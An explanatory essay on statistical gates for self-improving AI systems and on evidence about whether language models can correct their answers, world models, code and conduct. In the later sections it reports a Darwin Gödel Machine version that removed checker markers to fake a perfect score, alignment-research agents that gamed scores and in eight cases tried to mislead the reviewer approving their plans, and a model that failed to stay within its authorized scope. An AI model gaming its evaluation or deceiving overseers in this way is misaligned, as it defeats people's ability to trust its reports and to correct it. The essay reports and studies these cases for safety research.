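A developer who can't prove that a change is an improvement can test it instead and accept a small chance of error. The chance of accepting at least one harmful change grows with the number of changes. If each accepted change has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 100 is harmful is about 63 per cent.

To keep the total at 1 per cent however many changes the system proposes, the developer can give each attempt a smaller share of the risk than the one before. One possible share for the n-th attempt is

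α_n = 0.01 / (n(n + 1))

which falls roughly as 1/n². Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), all the shares together come to exactly 0.01, even over endless attempts. The chance that any test wrongly approves a change is at most the sum of the separate chances, and this holds whether or not the tests are independent.

Wu and colleagues use shares of this kind in the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. The developer first fixes the proposed version, then scores the old and new versions on the same fresh cases. Let X_i be the new version's score minus the old one's on case i, between −1 and 1. One of their tests works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction λ of it on the new version each time, so that after m cases the gambler has

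(1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λX_m)

If the new version is no better on average, this wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system therefore adopts the change if the wealth reaches 1/α_n.

Suppose a new controller does better than the old one in 62.5 per cent of cases and worse in the rest, and λ is 0.2. The wealth then grows by about 3 per cent per case, and the number of cases it typically needs rises slowly:

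| Attempt | Share of the risk | Wealth needed | Cases needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 200 | 175 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,070 |

The required wealth grows as n², but a quantity that multiplies at a steady rate reaches n² in a time proportional to the logarithm of n. Keeping within the risk budget therefore takes little extra testing. Confirming small improvements takes much more. For a test with a fixed number of cases, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that grows as 1/μ², where μ is the true average improvement. At the hundredth attempt, about 5,500 cases are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting an improvement of 0.1, but an improvement of 0.01 takes about 550,000. A system that has already made its large improvements will need more and more cases to confirm the later, smaller ones.

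If the developer collects at most a fixed number of cases per attempt, the system will probably stop changing. Suppose the limit is ten cases, each of which the new version either wins or loses. A version that is no better could win all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. From the third attempt on, each attempt's share of the total risk is smaller than that, so even ten wins out of ten aren't enough to accept the new version. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that when the evidence from each attempt is bounded in a suitable sense and the total risk is finite, the system almost surely accepts only finitely many changes.

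### How the rules perform

Wu and colleagues tested their rule on a program that computes areas under curves and could change how finely it divided each curve. In 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each, a gate that used only a quick check of eight cases accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7 per cent, against 75.8 per cent for the quick check), but it used almost nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 per cent error for each attempt also accepted no harmful changes, and it needed fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

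The drawback of caution was clearer in simulations with artificial improvements. When the largest available improvements were small, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with an error from about 4 per cent to 0.15 per cent. But it also reduced the number of useful changes by about three quarters, from 1.3 per run to 0.3, and nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference.

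In one short demonstration on a neural network, the rule accepted a change in training that raised the network's image-recognition accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected a second change whose apparent gain disappeared on 25,000 fresh draws. Wu and colleagues treat their earlier, longer learning runs as exploratory because in several cases the recorded bounds don't support the changes the system reportedly adopted.

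A developer can allow more changes by limiting the proportion of bad ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) bounds the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. Its gate, TRUST, also makes bets against the hypothesis that a change is bad, but each accepted change makes room for another possible error without raising the proportion, so later tests can be more lenient. A language model recommends how much of the remaining error budget to use on each proposal. Poor recommendations can waste the budget but can't break the guarantee, because the gate never exceeds the budget.

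Gao and colleagues tested the gate on agents that changed their own prompts, memory and workflow while the underlying language model stayed fixed. The agents answered questions or wrote programs, with 200 examples available for checking changes. A greedy gate, which accepted any change that scored higher on the examples it checked, let through changes that brought no improvement about 46 per cent of the time. TRUST did so less than 3 per cent of the time. Agents using TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, against 23.6 with the greedy gate, though the greedy gate did better in two of the six settings. Of two gates modelled on the Statistical Gödel Machine, one rejected every proposal and the other accepted three out of 900.

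This is expected with so few examples. Under the fixed-size test, a change allotted 1/200 of the risk would need a lead of about 23 points over 200 cases.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. In the main experiments, it guaranteed only that at most 30 per cent of accepted changes, on average, would lose 10 points or more. Ten successive changes that each lost 9 points would ruin an agent, but none would count as an error. Wu and colleagues note that researchers on medical software have studied this kind of gradual decline as "bio-creep". The guarantee also needs a correction for reusing the same examples, and Gao and colleagues don't yet know how to determine the right size from data. Limiting the proportion of harmful changes makes sense for prompts that someone can restore the next day, but one change in ten would be far too many if it disabled the alarm at the plant.

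All these rules test an average score on a declared objective. The trick of rinsing the sensor would pass a gate that scores the controller by its solvent reading, and a change that is slightly better in storms but disastrous in a spill would pass a gate that scores safe water on ordinary days. Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. They also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of spent risk outside the part that the system may modify, and something other than the system must protect that boundary.

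### Changes that make learning harder

A change an agent makes to itself can raise its current score but make it harder for the agent to learn from later data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that, like a Gödel machine, changes itself only after a proof, but the proof has to show only an immediate rise in a utility that the agent computes from limited evidence. They ask under what conditions the agent keeps a generalization bound that holds for every data distribution.

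According to the paper, the guarantee still holds after the agent changes itself if and only if the set of all hypotheses it could reach through such changes has bounded capacity. Bounding the capacity of only the class it is using now is not enough. For yes-or-no answers, the measure of capacity is the VC dimension.

Suppose the controller decides when to shut the intake from the sign of a polynomial in the chlorine reading. A polynomial of degree d can produce every pattern of answers on d + 1 different readings, so the VC dimension grows with the degree. If the controller raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to 1,000 past decisions, it may reach degree 999, which can fit any answers to 1,000 different readings, even random ones. The final fit is then no evidence that the rule will work on new readings, even though every step improved the fit.

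Limiting the size of each class separately isn't enough. A class with only one rule has no capacity, but if the controller can switch to any of a trillion such classes after seeing the data, it is effectively choosing among a trillion rules. Wang and colleagues therefore propose two gates. The new version must beat the old one on separate data by a fixed margin, and its hypotheses must stay within a capacity limit set by the amount of training data.

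*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to correction by people. Human feedback and tests for dangerous behaviour are also limited data, so after enough unrestricted changes, a correction that once taught the system a general lesson may affect only the cases it was given for. This is a plausible danger, but the theorem doesn't show that it will happen. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses that guarantee but may still generalize. Large neural networks, for example, have enough capacity to memorize random labels, yet they learn well from real images.

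### Classifiers and verifiers as gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, claims that some gates can't support endless safe change. At each step a system proposes new parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects them. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th proposal if it is unsafe, and t_n the probability if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δ_n to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of the t_n to be infinite, so that the system never stops changing.

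A classifier judges a proposal by some of its features. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that any set of features with a positive chance of occurring in safe proposals also has a positive chance of occurring in unsafe ones. If no features were ever more than K times as likely in safe proposals as in unsafe ones, t_n could be at most Kδ_n, and a finite total risk would immediately make the total of the t_n finite too. Scrivens allows the ratio to be unlimited, provided that very large values are rare enough, and gets

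t_n ≤ C · δ_n^β

for constants C and β, with β between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.75 and δ_n is 1/n². Then t_n is at most C/n^1.5, and these terms add up to only about 2.6C over all time. The same argument works whenever the risk falls as a power of n greater than 1, if the overlap is strong enough for a suitable β.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the impossibility. If the risk falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n), its total is still finite, but a classifier may be able to accept infinitely many safe changes. For that case Scrivens relies on a limit for finite runs. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A classifier that lets through 1 per cent of unsafe proposals can accept about 9 per cent of safe ones. If it is allowed to let through only one unsafe proposal in a million, it can accept about 87 safe ones in a million. So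 over a million steps with total risk capped at 1, it accepts at most about 87 safe changes, while a verifier that proves safety and accepts half of all safe proposals would accept 500,000.

Scrivens's verifier starts with parameters θ₀ that are known to be safe by a margin m. If moving the parameters by a distance d can change the system's behaviour by at most L·d, then every setting closer to θ₀ than

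r = m / L

is safe, so the gate accepts exactly those settings. If L is correct, it never accepts an unsafe one.

This works, but it doesn't show that verifiers and classifiers differ in principle. The ball of radius r contains only safe settings. If safe proposals sometimes fall in it, the overlap assumption is false for any classifier with access to the parameters, and such a classifier could use the same ball. The verifier has an advantage because it uses a proved fact about L and has access to all the parameters, whereas the classifier uses only a few features. Scrivens comes close to admitting this by including systems that restrict their changes to a region already verified as safe in the list of exceptions.

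The theorem also assumes that the evidence stays equally informative. The Statistical Gödel Machine can collect more cases at each attempt, which makes good and bad changes easier to tell apart, so the theorem does not rule out endless progress for it. When the evidence is bounded, Wu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Scrivens.

Accepting endlessly many safe changes also doesn't guarantee endless improvement, because the verifier's t_n counts safe proposals whether or not they make the system better. A system confined to one ball around θ₀ can keep changing forever without getting much better. For it to improve further, someone would have to verify a new centre.

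Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, with about 147,000 adjustable parameters. All 50 settings tried inside the ball were safe, but by the 3/n rule up to 6 per cent of such settings could still be unsafe. "Safe" here meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, which has little to do with harm. Scrivens also estimated L from sampled changes and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the absence of false acceptances depends on an unproved number. The reported margin and L would give a radius of about 97, but a separate cap at half the size of the starting parameters reduced it to 2.53. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether the formula puts the boundary in the right place. When L was bounded by analysis instead, the ball for a model with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter network had room for about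 two training steps.

### Explained changes and safety cases

Kosoy suggested in 2018 that agents should treat a dangerous self-modification as a trap, since a system that has damaged its own judgment may be unable to undo the change. The advisor in her scheme, who already protects the agent from other traps, would then protect it from this one. At first, the AI would only propose changes to itself, and the advisor would decide whether to adopt them. Each proposal would need a written explanation of why the change is safe and useful. Kosoy expected these explanations to be honest for the same reason as the entries in the advisor's diary.

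She also sketched a way to analyse the process as a game in which every possible version of the agent is a player and the current version chooses which player moves next. If changes to the agent's goals count as traps, the remaining versions all share the same goals, and a guarantee for cooperative games of this kind, which she had not proved, would also cover self-modification. She gave the subject low priority because the idea of extremely rapid self-improvement had little rigorous support and the first very capable AI might not improve itself at all.

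The proposal lets a person reject a change for reasons that no score captures, for example because it makes the controller ignore one of its sensors. But it restricts the AI to changes that the advisor could explain, and the risk of wrongly approving a harmful change still accumulates with each attempt. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent with the shares used above, the advisor's probability of making this mistake at the hundredth attempt would have to be no more than about one in a million. No human reviewer is that reliable, so the advisor would need statistical tests as well.

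In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. British regulators already require them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Training changes a model's weights too often for anyone to review each change, so a safety case would have to cover the whole run or the stretch up to the next checkpoint. It could include results from a statistical gate, but it would also need arguments that the gate's score reflects the harm of concern and that the model can't tamper with the gate during training.

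## Evidence on whether current systems correct themselves

A gate can reject a harmful change, but something still has to propose good ones. Experimental results on whether AI systems can do this differ depending on how the system learns that it has made a mistake. If the plant's controller rereads its four instruments, goes over its earlier reasoning and changes its diagnosis, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because the controller has received no new information. If it instead sends a water sample to a laboratory and changes its diagnosis because of the result, it is using an outside signal. For a language model, an outside signal might be an answer key, the results of running a program's tests, or a benchmark score. Correction with an outside signal has worked well, but results without one are mixed, and the clearest successes are on problems where the answer can be checked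 using the question itself.

### Correcting answers

In 2023, the usual way to get a language model to correct itself was to prompt it to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, look for problems in their answers and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and to 89 after two. Llama 2's fell from 62 per cent to 36.5 after two rounds. With the main prompts, all four models finished with lower scores than they started with on every test they took. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

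Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 41.8 per cent. Even the improvement with the key may have little to do with better reasoning. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the remaining ones each time it was told it was wrong would reach about 88 per cent after two rounds.

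Revision can easily harm a model that is usually right, because it has many correct answers to spoil and few wrong ones to repair. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − A)R − AH

Zhang (2026) used this formula in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 models with public weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, initially answered 17 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35 per cent of the wrong ones and made 19 per cent of the right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 percentage points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95 per cent would lose about 16 points, and one that started at about 65 per cent would break even.

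Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. So the failure that Huang and colleagues found was still common in 2026, but on two of the three tests it no longer affected most models. The procedure differed between models, so these counts are closer to a survey than a controlled comparison.

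Zhang also trained a filter to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent when it revised every answer, but rose to 86 per cent when the filter determined which answers to revise. On Corr2Cause, another model would have gained nearly 28 points by revising every answer, but missed that gain with the filter. Zhang treats the filter's results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the test examples were independent of the tuning.

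Training can make revision more reliable. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tried fine-tuning a model on recorded corrections. The model either learned to fix the recorded mistakes but not its own new ones, or learned to give its best answer first and not change it. They then used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, they reward good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to what the model would have written without this training. In the second, they reward both attempts and add a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for the reverse.

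Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was 11.2 percentage points less accurate on its second attempt at 500 competition mathematics problems than on its first. Afterwards, it was 4.4 points more accurate on its second attempt. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent. The model used no answer key during the test, but training required one, so the method depends on having many problems with known answers. Kumar and colleagues also trained it on only one round of revision per problem.

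### Whether models see their own mistakes

A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by inserting the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own earlier output. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 cases when the error appears to be the user's, but in only 21 when it appears to be its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average over 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so these models often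 had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. Fine-tuning one model on about 5,300 examples that included error correction reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. However, these figures come from errors that Tsui planted. When models were shown errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they fixed only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, in which case checking more reliably would not have helped.

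Reasoning models also seem to do most of their useful correction before they give an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight of them wrote after their first candidate answer. More than 90 per cent of these later reflections repeated that answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. This is partly because an accurate model has few wrong answers to change. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

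Models are biased when they grade their own work, and more reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for faults in real software and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. When patches were presented in a new conversation as a user's submissions, models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when models rated each patch in the same reply in which they wrote it, mainly because they rated failing patches too highly. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect, so developers could avoid much of the bias by starting a new conversation for each review.

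### Answers that are easy to check

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the solver has to make each of a list of statements true or false so that all of a set of conditions hold. Finding a solution may take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared such problems with expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after revision.

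| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 per cent of the problems. On the exam, Gemini Pro corrected its answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3 per cent, so it gained very little. The SAT result is the best evidence for correction without an outside signal, and it is convincing for problems of that kind. But an SAT problem states the conditions that a right answer must satisfy,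 so a model can check its answer against them almost as it would against an answer key. Someone diagnosing a river polluted with solvent has no such list of conditions.

Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, not with other uses of the same computing time. Huang and colleagues had found that, with nine responses each, a simple vote among independent answers was right 88.2 per cent of the time on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model was right 83 per cent of the time. Some of the gain on the exam might therefore come from making a second attempt, not from finding a mistake in the first.

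### Correcting a world model

The case for relying on good reasoning depends on a system being able to repair the description of the world behind its answers, which is harder than repairing one answer. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns, and then reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. The networks predicted turns well enough to suggest that they had such a description, and the best one chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. Yet the maps bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and route planning broke down when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours.

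In a similar test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had a network predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then gave it a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law was different for different parts of the data. In effect, the network had learned the shapes of the orbits, which Kepler described, without learning Newton's explanation for them.

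The paper's general test for this is an "inductive bias probe", which is easiest to understand in the board game Othello. The researchers label every board position 0 or 1 at random, give a trained network a few labelled games, and look at how it labels others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network represents the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and it should usually be able to give different labels to different positions. The networks tended instead to group positions that allowed the same next moves, which was enough to predict a legal move.

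The orbit network shows a weakness in the premise that a faulty world model produces errors the system can detect. It forecast orbits accurately, so its forecasts provided little evidence that it needed a better theory. The fault appeared only when the researchers gave it a different kind of task.

The taxi result now looks different because Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map in the internal activity of the network that Vafa's team had trained on random walks. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they inserted the network's code for one intersection and followed it with a move, the code for the correct next intersection grew more than the code for any other intersection for 77 per cent of the streets.

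According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network had learned the streets but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping codes, and when the signal for the current position is weak, the code for another intersection can take over. This happens mainly when the taxi has already travelled far and still has far to go, a situation that made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. The network made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of rides in that test, and on 25.6 per cent when detours were forced.

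The network corrects some of these slips on its own. It usually confuses an intersection with one that allows the same turns, so its next move is still legal, and it then recovers the right position from its record of recent positions. But it corrects only its position, on a map that is already accurate. For the more serious slips, the researchers strengthened the position signal themselves, which greatly reduced the chance of an illegal move. Their analysis doesn't settle the case of the orbit network, but it shows that we can infer little about whether a network has a good world model from either poor performance in unfamiliar conditions or good performance in familiar ones.

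Agents that collect their own data might repair such gaps, because they can test what they are unsure of. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had people and AI agents explore 43 small grid worlds, then predict hidden parts of a scene, notice when something had changed, or plan a route to a goal. The 517 people did better than five leading reasoning models in every environment and on all three kinds of task. People also used a larger share of their actions to reset the world, which lets an experimenter try one change at a time from the same starting point.

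The models' scores depended on the wording of their instructions, though the gap remained large with every wording. The models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about models from late 2026. The lesson about resets will stay relevant for longer, because an agent that improves its world model by restarting its environment cannot use that method on something that can't be restarted, such as a river.

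### Correcting methods and code

The best-known system that rewrites its own methods is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) described in a paper of the same name. It is a coding agent that edits its own program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change was worth making, but this one only has to test it. The system keeps an archive of its versions and repeats these steps:

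1. It picks a version from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that this version failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The version edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new version takes a set of programming tests and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of a sample of real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout. The gains came from better tools and procedures, such as more precise file editing and making several attempts before choosing one. Because this version was the best of many, its score is partly due to luck, but luck cannot explain most of a 30-point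 increase.

This is good evidence that a system can improve its own methods when tests show which changes work. The same project also produced a clear example of a system gaming its evaluation. The researchers wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools, for example to run tests, when it hadn't. They measured these false claims with a checker that looked for markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been told not to. Like rinsing the solvent sensor, this improved the measurement without fixing the problem. The researchers could find out what had happened because they had a record of every change.

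An agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at improving itself, so these gains might accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. In an invented example, 10 per cent more capability speeds up research by 5 per cent, and each extra per cent of research speed adds 0.8 per cent to capability. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. A first gain of 10 per cent then leads to a second of 4 per cent and a third of 1.6 per cent, and the total levels off at about 17 per cent. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

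In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. They also acknowledge that AI systems may improve more at the benchmarks used in AI research than at other valuable work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit that possibility and a broader improvement equally well, because the researchers selected and scored its versions on programming.

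### Correcting conduct

In the Anthropic paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could train bad behaviour out of small public models. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, power seeking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour, received its benchmark scores and tried again.

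A method's score is the fraction of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a benchmark result from 60 to 80 per cent, for instance, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

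The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. But some of the gaps stayed wide. In two of the runs on flattering agreement, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

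A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognize as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

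This is correction by a separate system with a given measure of success, not self-correction. People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and a separate evaluator decided what counted as progress. The small models supplied much of their own training data but didn't detect their own failures. Chen and colleagues make clear that if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to work towards.

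In a further experiment, closer to self-correction, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released model. It was trained on only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same type of audit, however, so this score is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through long further training on other tasks.

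Events at OpenAI a month later are a reason for caution about how broadly such methods apply. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The case does not contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, since it concerns a different company, a much more capable model and a different test. It also does not show that automated repair failed, because the reports don't establish which repairs OpenAI tried.

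By these accounts, OpenAI's tests found a serious fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and people decided to hold the model back. The episode shows that a leading developer could detect such a fault in its newest model without having a fix ready in time for the release. Chen and colleagues had warned of a similar difficulty. They could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and testing each possible fix would then take days too.
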